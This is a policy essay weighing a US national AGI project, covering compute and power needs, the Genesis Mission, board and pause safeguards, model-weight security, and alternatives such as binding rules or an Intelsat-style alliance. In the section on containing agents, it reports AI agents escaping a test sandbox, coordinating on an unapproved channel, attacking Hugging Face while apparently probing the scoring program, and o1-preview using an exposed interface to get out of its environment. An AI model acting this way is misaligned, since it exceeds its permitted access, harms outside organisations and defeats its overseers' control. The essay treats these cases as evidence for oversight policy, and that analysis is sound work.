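Later data make the number of chips look plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading American developers used a combined equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Their total would reach 27 million by the end of 2027 if it slightly more than doubled each year, and OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. But OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products to around a billion people. A project that kept such products running might have only half the chips for training.

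Berg and Ho's estimate for electricity looks too low. They expected the 27 million H100-equivalents to need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), or about 270 watts each. OpenAI's chips used about 1,090 watts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. The worldwide figure was about 670 watts, judging by the totals in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Even if the project's chips were twice as efficient as these, it would need roughly 9 to 15 GW. The 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 would probably not be enough, contrary to what Berg and Ho thought, though the project could spread the training over several sites.

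The date has also become unrealistic, because nobody has started such a project. Berg and Ho warned that developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one. They added that the crisis most likely to prompt a national project, such as a war over Taiwan, could also cut off the project's chip supply.

Pooling compute would help even without new spending. OpenAI had the most compute of the five developers, about 28% of their total, so a merged project would have had about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. If each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to a country's lead, as the Institute for Progress calculates, pooling would add about six months. The gain would be smaller if the project had to keep serving the developers' customers.

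### The Genesis Mission

The US government already has an AI programme called the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House named Apollo as the inspiration the same day in *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025).

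The Genesis Mission uses AI for science and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy is building a shared platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and federal scientific data. Researchers are meant to use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses, in some cases with robotic laboratories.

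The Genesis Mission chose 297 projects in its first year from more than 5,000 proposals. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest of these is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 Phase II projects, on subjects including fusion, rare-earth elements and enzyme design (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*).

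About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Industry partners have pledged another $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help. Even if the mission used all of this in one year, the total would be about 6% of the $130 billion that a programme on the historical scale would cost.

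Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft would cap mission-related work at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting money from other research (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

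The Genesis Mission is not a national project in the sense used here. Officials choose which scientific projects to fund, but they do not decide what OpenAI or Google trains. Companies volunteer some of their compute and keep the rest for themselves, and the executive order that created the mission gives the government no power to stop rival efforts. Research teams usually own their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

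The mission could still become the starting point for a national project. Under the order, the platform should be able to support "large-scale model training", and the department is learning how to connect its laboratories with private suppliers. The energy secretary must also report every year on any new legal powers the mission needs. A request for authority to direct private compute would be an early sign that the mission's purpose was changing.

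### Four ways to create a project

The government could buy one or more AI developers and get their model weights at once, but the price would be very high. News reports put Anthropic's value above $900 billion, which is about seven years of spending at 0.4% of GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use, so the government would still have to make deals with the cloud companies that rent it to them. The researchers could also resign right after the sale.

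Merging efforts by contract would be cheaper. The government could pay several developers to lend staff and compute to a joint project and let them keep the rest of their business. The Manhattan Project offers a precedent. The chemical company DuPont built and ran a plutonium plant for the project in return for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But developers would have to agree to the contracts, and any that stayed out would remain rivals unless the government also restricted them.

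The government could try to compel unwilling companies to take part. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much compute to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would be close to nationalisation, although the companies would keep their owners. She adds that a president might not be able to do this in practice, especially without the support of Congress or the courts. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

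A new government laboratory would not have to take over any company, but it would start without a frontier model or experienced staff. Los Alamos tested a bomb little more than two years after it opened, partly because leading physicists were willing to move to the New Mexico desert during a war. In peacetime, a laboratory paying government salaries would struggle to recruit AI researchers.

A government in a hurry would probably sign contracts with willing companies, put legal pressure on the others and do the most sensitive work at sites it owned. Contracts would be the easiest arrangement to undo because they expire, whereas a government that had bought a developer would have to find a buyer for it.

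### Safety features for a centralised project

Drawing on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a centralised US AGI project safer. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report on models at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability |
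| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but a longer halt needs senior approval |
| Board | Civilian experts can refuse to let the project train a larger model or put one to use |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks whether safety measures work, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe |
| Verification | A separate project develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty limiting AI |
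| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate body tracks rivals and plans for events such as theft, threats of war or a coup from inside the project |
| Plan for automated research | The project limits how much authority it gives to AI researchers and how far they may speed up its work |

To pause a run, an employee would tell a designated colleague, who would stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If the danger seemed credible, the board would decide whether to resume. Toyota has a similar system, in which any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

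A saboteur could abuse this power, but the project could afford many false alarms. At $130 billion a year, stopping all work for an hour would cost about $15 million. Doing so every day would waste about 4% of the budget.

The board is the most important safeguard, because Congress would give it the legal power to refuse approval. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to proceed. A safety case would be required before training began, after its first phase, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to more data or systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each time. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to other officials.

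Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board in much the same way as the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. That may not make the board independent enough. Trump dismissed one of the commission's members in June 2025, and a president impatient for AGI might do the same to a board that kept refusing.

She wants to keep intelligence on rivals separate from development because developers might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious.

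A single project would have one safety advantage over competing companies, since it could pause without worrying that a less careful American developer would overtake it, though foreign developers still might. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely, because nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and she believes the project should accept the delay. But a government that had pooled the country's compute to stay ahead of China might be tempted to overrule its board.

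## The case for a national project

Supporters of a national project have to show that private companies would do worse than a government, and that stricter rules for those companies would not be enough. They don't have to believe that a government would run the project well. Their arguments concern security, command, competition with China, safety and public ownership.

### Keeping model weights from a rival state

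The security argument has three premises:

1. A rival state will try to steal the most capable models.
2. Private companies cannot stop it.
3. A government could.

Few people dispute the first premise. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts to find out what it would take to stop the theft of model weights. It identified 38 ways to steal them, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and defined five levels of security.

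| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-step logins and basic staff training |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Few people with access, through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
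| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and formally verified hardware |

Limiting outgoing data helps protect a frontier model from theft because its weights can fill terabytes. If the hardware lets out only one gigabyte a day, a thief needs more than five years to copy a two-terabyte model. But a company that serves a billion people has to send out far more than that every day. RAND doubts that current methods can secure future models that have to interact with the internet, according to SecurityWeek.

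Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, make the strongest claims about how weak the companies' defences are. They interviewed more than 100 specialists for Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two flaws together would have let someone copy the company's best model unnoticed, and that managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. A former special forces operator described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data centre for at least six months.

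An expert who works with the labs estimated that they would need 18 months to two years to reach level 4. If they had started when the Gladstone report came out in April 2025, they would get there between October 2026 and April 2027. Level 5 would almost certainly require new data centres.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the sources are anonymous and parts of the report are blacked out. The public cases are more modest. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint. The OpenAI engineer arrested in October allegedly hid his recorder behind a television in an executive conference room and photographed other parts of the office. Neither case involved stolen weights, and both involved insiders, the kind of threat that level 3 is meant to stop.

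If China could take any American model at will, Chinese companies would probably not still be months behind, and Alibaba would probably not need the 151 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges. Harris and Harris answer that Beijing may wait until an American lab is close to superintelligence, then steal the model and sabotage the lab. That is possible, but the evidence would also fit if China had tried to steal the weights and failed.

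Ideas are easier to steal than model weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight, explained in ten minutes, could make training ten times as efficient. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures for compute, such an insight would be worth almost a year, longer than most estimates of the American lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal this kind of knowledge, but finds that companies can do a lot to protect it. Many may already take the measures it recommends at the lower levels.

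An obvious objection to the third premise is that governments leak too. RAND includes several US intelligence agencies in its examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Soviet spies also stole the design of the atomic bomb from Los Alamos.

Supporters can reply that a government has advantages no company can match. It knows about foreign spies' secret methods, can vet and watch staff much more closely, and can legally disrupt the spies' operations. Harris and Harris think a project relying on defence alone would fail. But one cyber specialist told them he knew of no ultra-secure project on the scale that level 5 would demand. Strict vetting would also make it harder for the project to recruit talented researchers. A senior researcher at one leading lab said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad. A government would probably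 protect the weights better than today's companies do, but nobody has shown that it could reach level 5.

### Who should command it

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would, at least at first, be the most powerful military weapon. Democracies put their weapons under elected governments, so he considers leaving this one to a company the radical choice. He thinks a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government.

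Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, because it favours institutions that have lasted. The armed forces could already seize power, he says, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have stopped them for centuries. By contrast, the special arrangements for governing AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

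His argument has a serious weakness. The officers who refuse illegal orders are among the people AI might replace, so the old institutions might not restrain a president who had superintelligence. Harris and Harris also warn that a national project could give an official appointed for four years more power than any leader in history.

The best reply is that a company has the same weakness and fewer checks. Nobody elects its chief executive, and Congress does not approve its budget. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the role of the company's new board was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. Harris and Harris suggest that a national project borrow from the nuclear chain of command. Several people would have to approve each major decision, and nobody could consult a highly persuasive model alone. These rules would have to be in place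 before the model is, because afterwards the people in charge would have little reason to accept them.

Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud companies, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. His argument does not require the government to buy the labs, and private companies could sell civilian applications of the technology once the first dangerous period was over. He points out that companies help to make nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. If the comparison is right, the state should hold the most dangerous model weights, whoever owns the developer.

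### Has Aschenbrenner's forecast come true?

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction. In June 2024 he wrote that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone thought it was a good idea. If a project starts by then, his prediction will have been correct, but that won't show that the project is wise.

| What he expected | What had happened by late November 2026 |
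|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| A sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 | The Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair reportedly gave banks emergency briefings on Anthropic's Mythos model, but Trump rejected global controls on AI |
| The leading labs merge, more or less voluntarily, between late 2026 and 2028 | No merger |
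| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | Congress refused a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office |
| An intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029 | Too early to judge |

His predictions about the warning signs have been more accurate than those about the government's response. Company leaders are at least discussing nationalisation. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in March 2026 that technology firms would bring it on themselves if they both destroyed office jobs and let down the military.

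The forecast has not failed, because the period it covers has only just begun and governments can change course quickly. Aschenbrenner notes that American officials ignored a British finding about the atomic bomb for months in 1941 and then launched a full-scale effort that December. But he forecasts only "some form" of project, so he could claim to have been right if the Pentagon paid one company to train a secret model, even though the labs would still be competing.

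He also argues that if a project is inevitable, it should start early, while there is still time to secure the labs and choose competent leaders. This advice depends on the forecast being right. If a project is merely possible, starting early could bring about one that might otherwise not have happened.

### Staying ahead of China

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made AGI the first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024. It asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, puts a government order ahead of all others. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the recommendation doesn't require the government to own a lab.

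The project's goal was unclear. According to MeriTalk, the Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive field, but added that they would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description is of superintelligence, so officials could disagree about whether the project was finished.

The Commission offered little evidence that a project was needed. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its judgement that the US and China were "neck and neck" across important technologies, with the leader varying by technology. Hyperdimensional found no other mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project in the 800-page report, even though it has a detailed section on competition in AI, and suspected that the Commission was testing the public's reaction. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's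 chief executive, said that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. His argument gives a reason to want a lead but doesn't show that a government project would produce one.

A better argument for a national project is that the American labs are splitting the country's chips and researchers among themselves. Pooling the five largest developers' compute might add about six months to the American lead.

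The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made countries more competitive. A merged project might back one approach and miss the one that works, while several companies would try different approaches and copy whatever succeeded. However, a single organisation can also try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work. It could afford to because money was hardly a constraint in wartime, whereas a peacetime Congress might cancel the alternatives to save money.

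The competition argument also depends on the security argument. If Chinese spies can steal whatever the merged project builds, pooling everyone's best ideas would give them a single target worth more than any lab today.

### Could one project slow down?

Aschenbrenner argues that American labs may need to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and that they can do this only if they act together. A single project could do so without being overtaken by a domestic rival.

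The race model by Armstrong and his co-authors gives some support to merging the labs, provided the merger does not make the race much more hostile. When teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is moderate, going from five teams to two cuts the average risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. But if the two remaining teams are the United States and China, and enmity between them is at its maximum, the risk returns to 67%.

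*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) calls the Commission's proposal a "suicide race". Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. He argues that nobody knows how to control a system that can improve itself, and that a race would leave no time to find out. He would rather the United States built AI tools for particular jobs.

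Supporters of a project are less certain that control is impossible, but their own evidence is not reassuring. When Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former researchers at leading labs how likely people were to lose control of superintelligence, typical answers ranged from 10% to 80%. These are guesses, but even 10% would be an intolerable risk for a power station. Yet the leaders of a project that Congress had funded to win a race would find it hard to explain a pause.

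### Would a state have contained the agents?

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence that private labs cannot always control the systems they have already built. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

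Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

Harris and Harris describe one of the earlier warnings, a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to retrieve a piece of text from a program that failed to start. The testers had left a control interface exposed by mistake. The model found it, used it to get out of its restricted environment and retrieved the text another way.

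A government laboratory might well have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories already do sensitive work on networks with no internet connection, and an agent on such a network could not have reached Hugging Face without help.

But a national project would also have reasons to take bigger risks. Harris and Harris want it to work closely with offensive operations from the start, and they say it might loosen an AI system's containment to let it support cyberattacks. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to stay inside a test, a military agent might have orders to break into foreign networks, where a mistake could start a crisis.

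The government's record with its own hacking tools is mixed. In 2017 the WannaCry attackers used a stolen NSA tool and disrupted hospitals across Britain. The NSA had known about the underlying flaw in Windows for years before it warned Microsoft. Secrecy could make it harder to learn from a similar failure in a national project. OpenAI and METR both published reports on the Hugging Face attack within seven weeks, and a secret project might not have admitted that its agents were responsible.

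Private companies can also slow down after a failure. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. This is some evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, but a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the three-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagines a project having to consider.

### The argument for public ownership

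Some on the American left want to nationalise AI because they do not trust its owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. He says the state should take it from its owners without compensation, and suggests using the Defense Production Act to do so. He describes this as a "sovereignty question", meaning that the people should hold such power.

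Ackerman points to a bill Anthropic has drafted that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He reads it as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal, and victims could still sue. His broader and stronger point is that a company that stands to profit from a model is helping to decide how much danger the public should accept.

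Others would nationalise AI companies only if they got into financial trouble. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI, because companies made it from humanity's collective work, and that any bailout should bring public ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, say a public owner could align the models with democratic values instead of profits. (This is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

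Confiscation would conflict with the US Constitution, which requires fair payment when the government takes private property. The Defense Production Act would not remove this requirement, since it lets the government have its orders filled first but not take over a company for free. A bailout would avoid the legal problem because the owners would have to agree to the terms.

Public ownership also poses a political problem. Ackerman objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the "Security State", but if the government seized them now, that same state would probably control the models. Supporters could reply that the Pentagon need not be the owner, since Congress could create a public corporation with an independent board and forbid it to do military work. That would suit Schneier and Sanders better than Ackerman, because a country that considered AI a weapon would be unlikely to keep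 it from its armed forces.

### Where rules would be enough

Most of these arguments support more state control without showing that the state has to own the developers.

| Argument | What the state would have to do | Could rules for private labs achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Set and test high standards, vet staff and hunt spies | Mostly, if the state helped to pay |
| Command | Decide when and how to use a dangerous model | Partly, because rules can forbid a use but not supply a model |
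| Competition | Concentrate chips and researchers | No, but contracts and priority orders might |
| Safety | Stop every domestic lab at the same time | Yes, if officials could act within days |
| Public ownership | Share the profits and choose the purpose | Taxes could share the profits, but choosing the purpose requires ownership or command |

Harris and Harris support the middle ground more than the title of their report suggests. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run a national project day to day. Harris and Harris recommend a public-private partnership in which officials closely supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They also say the NSA should help secure every frontier lab, whether or not there is a national project.

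Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, when officials might have to make life-or-death choices every week on unclear evidence. Ordinary rule-making can indeed take years, but a law could give an official the power to halt training at every lab at once. The official would need to know what was happening inside the labs to use that power well. Harris and Harris report that some labs filter what they tell the government through their policy teams, and they want officials to speak directly to researchers. Inspectors stationed at the labs could do that without the government owning the labs.

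Such rules may be hard to pass. Axios (2025) found that outcompeting China had broad support in both parties, but that the Trump administration and Congress had little interest in regulating AI. In September 2026 Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have made companies install a kill switch. Congress may be more willing to back a race with China than a safety rule. This is a reason to expect a national project, but it does not show that one would work better.

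The case for a national project, rather than regulation alone, is strongest for a model that is too dangerous to sell. If the model is safe only in an isolated building where private customers can't use it, a company has no commercial reason to train it. The state would have to pay for the work and, as the only customer, would probably expect to direct it.

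## The case against a national project and the alternatives

Critics of a national project doubt that a state should pay for a model too dangerous to sell, which might never exist without state funding. They say a national project would concentrate power, provoke rivals, hasten a race that nobody can win, copy the wrong historical example and slow innovation.

### One project and one centre of power

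Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging US and allied efforts to build AGI is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power.

Rival labs have the expertise to notice if a developer hides something in its models, and merging them into one project would remove that check. A project without competitors would also have less reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else with weaker AI. And because there is only one president, a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several projects would.

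Good design could limit the damage from a national project. For example, many companies could adapt and sell the project's models, and the law could forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media. But competing companies sell their best products because they would otherwise lose customers. A monopoly would sell its best products only while its rules required it to, and it might ignore the rules once it was powerful enough.

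The effect on security is less clear. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate labs combined. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than China, which would have the skill and an even stronger motive to steal.

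Merging American labs into a national project would reduce racing among them, though regulation could also reduce it somewhat. Competition also has benefits, since labs check one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead over China and allow time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, and a president who had set up the project to beat China would find it hard to slow down.

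Forethought calls its paper a rough research note and says it could easily be wrong. A supporter of a national project can point to the doubts it lists, such as that the government may be able to secure only one project, or that Congress may never regulate competing labs well. The conclusion also depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought's researchers put the chance below 10%, and someone who thought it was 50% might accept more concentration of power in return for less racing.

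Forethought disputes some supporters' claim that a single project is inevitable. It argues that rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI cost $100 billion and brought in $250 billion, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. To stop one lab from getting too far ahead, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model. However, each sale would create another copy that spies could steal.

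The argument about power is the strongest part of Forethought's case. Merging the labs removes competition between them by definition, whereas the effects on security and racing depend heavily on how China responds. But several labs would restrain a president less than they restrain one another, since a president can switch suppliers.

### Provoking rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed the MAIM theory of deterrence by sabotage, oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rival states to take countermeasures that would make the United States less safe. They object that such a project assumes "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). They would prefer research spread across governments, companies and universities.

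Supporters of a national project can answer that rivals already have reason to worry. In early 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project", although it had no such project. A single project might also make bargaining with rivals easier, because a president could halt it with one order, whereas pausing five private labs might need a new law. That would help little if the project were so secret that rivals could not check whether it had stopped.

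The danger comes more from seeking sole control of AI than from state ownership. A private company that sought to dominate AI with Washington's open support would also alarm Beijing, while a state project that shared its results would alarm it less.

### A race nobody can win

Max Tegmark's objection applies to any developer of AGI, public or private. He argues that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself. If nobody could control it, the country that built it first would gain nothing. Tegmark calls the contest with China a "hopium war" because he thinks the hope of controlling AGI is a delusion.

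Two parts of this argument need more support. An AI that was better than people at research could probably improve itself, but the pace would also depend on chips and on how long experiments take. Slow improvement would give people more time to react. Tegmark also says scientists agree that nobody knows how to control AGI. No one has shown that they can, but researchers disagree widely about how great the danger is, as Harris and Harris found when they asked people at the leading labs.

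Supporters can reply that private labs are already in this race, and that fewer projects would mean fewer chances of disaster. If five labs each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did. A merger would reduce the risk by less than this suggests, because labs use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. But if Tegmark is right, governments should stop the private labs as well, so his argument is not a reason to prefer them to a national project.

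### The wrong historical example

Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now everywhere in American policy debates. She points out that a nuclear weapon does harm directly, when a leader launches it, whereas a released AI model may do harm later, when other people misuse it. But she finds the comparison useful as a warning about power. The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies likewise make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. The warning also applies to a national project, because it would answer to the president.

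The Manhattan Project had one product, while AI has thousands of uses. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* adds that the US government started and ran the atomic project, whereas private companies built today's AI. Most military technology is closer to AI in this respect. Armed forces depend on steel, computers and jet engines, but governments usually leave these to private industry and keep secret only what turns them into a particular weapon.

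Chessen and Martell, who prefer the Apollo programme as a model, use nuclear power to show how losing public trust can harm a technology. By their count, nuclear power caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with bombs helped turn people against it. They also warn that China is very good at giant state construction projects and might win such a contest. Their programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for power stations, shared data, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect.

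The programme is more like the agricultural extension service, which sends advisers to help American farmers use new methods, than like Apollo, which had a single goal and a deadline and has little in common with it. Chessen and Martell also mention the extension service. As they describe the programme, it would not require the government to take over frontier development, so it could go ahead alongside any of the alternatives below.

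Supporters of a national project can draw a different lesson from the Manhattan Project. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes calls to bring public and private talent together around AI infrastructure. According to The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), the real lessons are talent and steady research funding. These are sensible aims, but a government can train scientists and fund universities without controlling a frontier lab.

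### Slower innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that societies find out which ideas work through competition. If the government owned all or part of AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical methods to pursue. He expects this to hurt innovation, and prefers to address AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to every company.

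Thierer also sees a risk to free speech. The US Constitution strictly limits the government's power to censor private companies but leaves the government largely free to decide what it says itself. Officials could therefore have much more influence over a state-owned chatbot's answers than over a private one's.

Supporters of a national project can point to counterexamples, including GPS, the Pentagon network that grew into the internet, and satellite communications. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T planned a satellite system that would mainly have served rich countries. The government instead created a company, COMSAT, to build a global system with foreign partners, and it reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) acknowledges that AT&T could probably have had a less extensive network working sooner.

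Thierer's objection is strongest for consumer products, where purchases show what works, and weaker for a model that is too dangerous to sell.

### Comparing the alternatives

Any alternative would have to deal with the dangers that make a national project attractive. The table compares how well each option would protect models from theft (security), prevent anyone from gaining unchecked control (power) and allow developers to stop when a model is dangerous (safety). It also compares how likely governments are to adopt each option (feasibility).

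| Option | Security | Power | Safety | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Strong state protection, but one very valuable target | The most concentrated | Could pause quickly if its leaders wanted to | Congress has not created one |
| Private labs under binding rules | Several targets, which the state could help protect | Several centres, though a president could press them all | Good if officials could act within days | Needs a law that Trump would probably veto |
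| Joint project of allies | More staff and sites to vet | Partners could restrain the leading state while it needed them | Members could pause together, but China might not | Possible, with difficult negotiations |
| Joint project of all major powers | Less reason to steal, but secrets spread further | The widest check on any one state | Could end the race | Very unlikely soon |
| Open global investment | Similar to private labs | Profits widely shared, control perhaps not | Depends on the host government | Partly in place, but large foreign stakes are unlikely |
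| Ban or pause | Fewer new models to steal | Nobody gains, if governments obey too | The strongest, if all leading states comply | Needs a law, and a treaty to last |

### Private labs under binding rules

Binding rules could achieve much of what a national project promises while leaving several developers in business. Under one rule Forethought suggests, labs would need a central body's approval for any training run meant to produce a significantly more capable model. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a similar power to a national project's safety board, but here it would apply to every lab. The government could also set high security standards and let companies work out how to meet them. If AGI were as profitable as the companies hope, they would have good reason to pay for the protection.

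A weakness of this option is that private labs depend on investors. The Hindustan Times opinion column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* argues that investors will stop funding the labs if the labs cannot sell the results of their research, or if free Chinese models drive down prices. The columnist expects the national security state to absorb the most advanced AI in that case. Strict rules on dangerous models could make this more likely by leaving companies with less to sell. The government could pay for some of the research, but it would then have more say in what the labs built.

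### A joint project

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a popular model for a shared AI project. Its member states contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN's founding treaty requires it to make its results available and rules out military work. An AI laboratory run on these terms could do useful safety research, but it could not keep a dangerous model's weights secret. The United States would also be unlikely to contribute much of its computing power in return for one vote among many.

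Intelsat, the organisation that owned the global satellite system, gave its leading member more control. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia created it in 1964. Members' votes depended on their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, the United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Later members could receive no more than 17% between them, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%. (The starting figure may be a slip for 61%. If every founder gave up 17% of its votes, 60.1% would fall to 49.9%, whereas 61% would fall to 50.6%.)

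The United States could block any decision, but it could not make the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. The United States could then go ahead with just those three partners, so Europe could delay the project but not stop it if the others stayed together.

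The founders agreed these terms within two years of the American law that created COMSAT, partly because only a few countries took part and they left the permanent rules for later. Those rules took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

AGI would be harder to share than communications satellites were, because it matters much more to armed forces and private companies own most of the chips. But the United States depends more on its allies for AGI, since Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Netherlands makes machines essential for producing them. Forethought thinks this dependence could get the allies better terms but might also slow negotiations.

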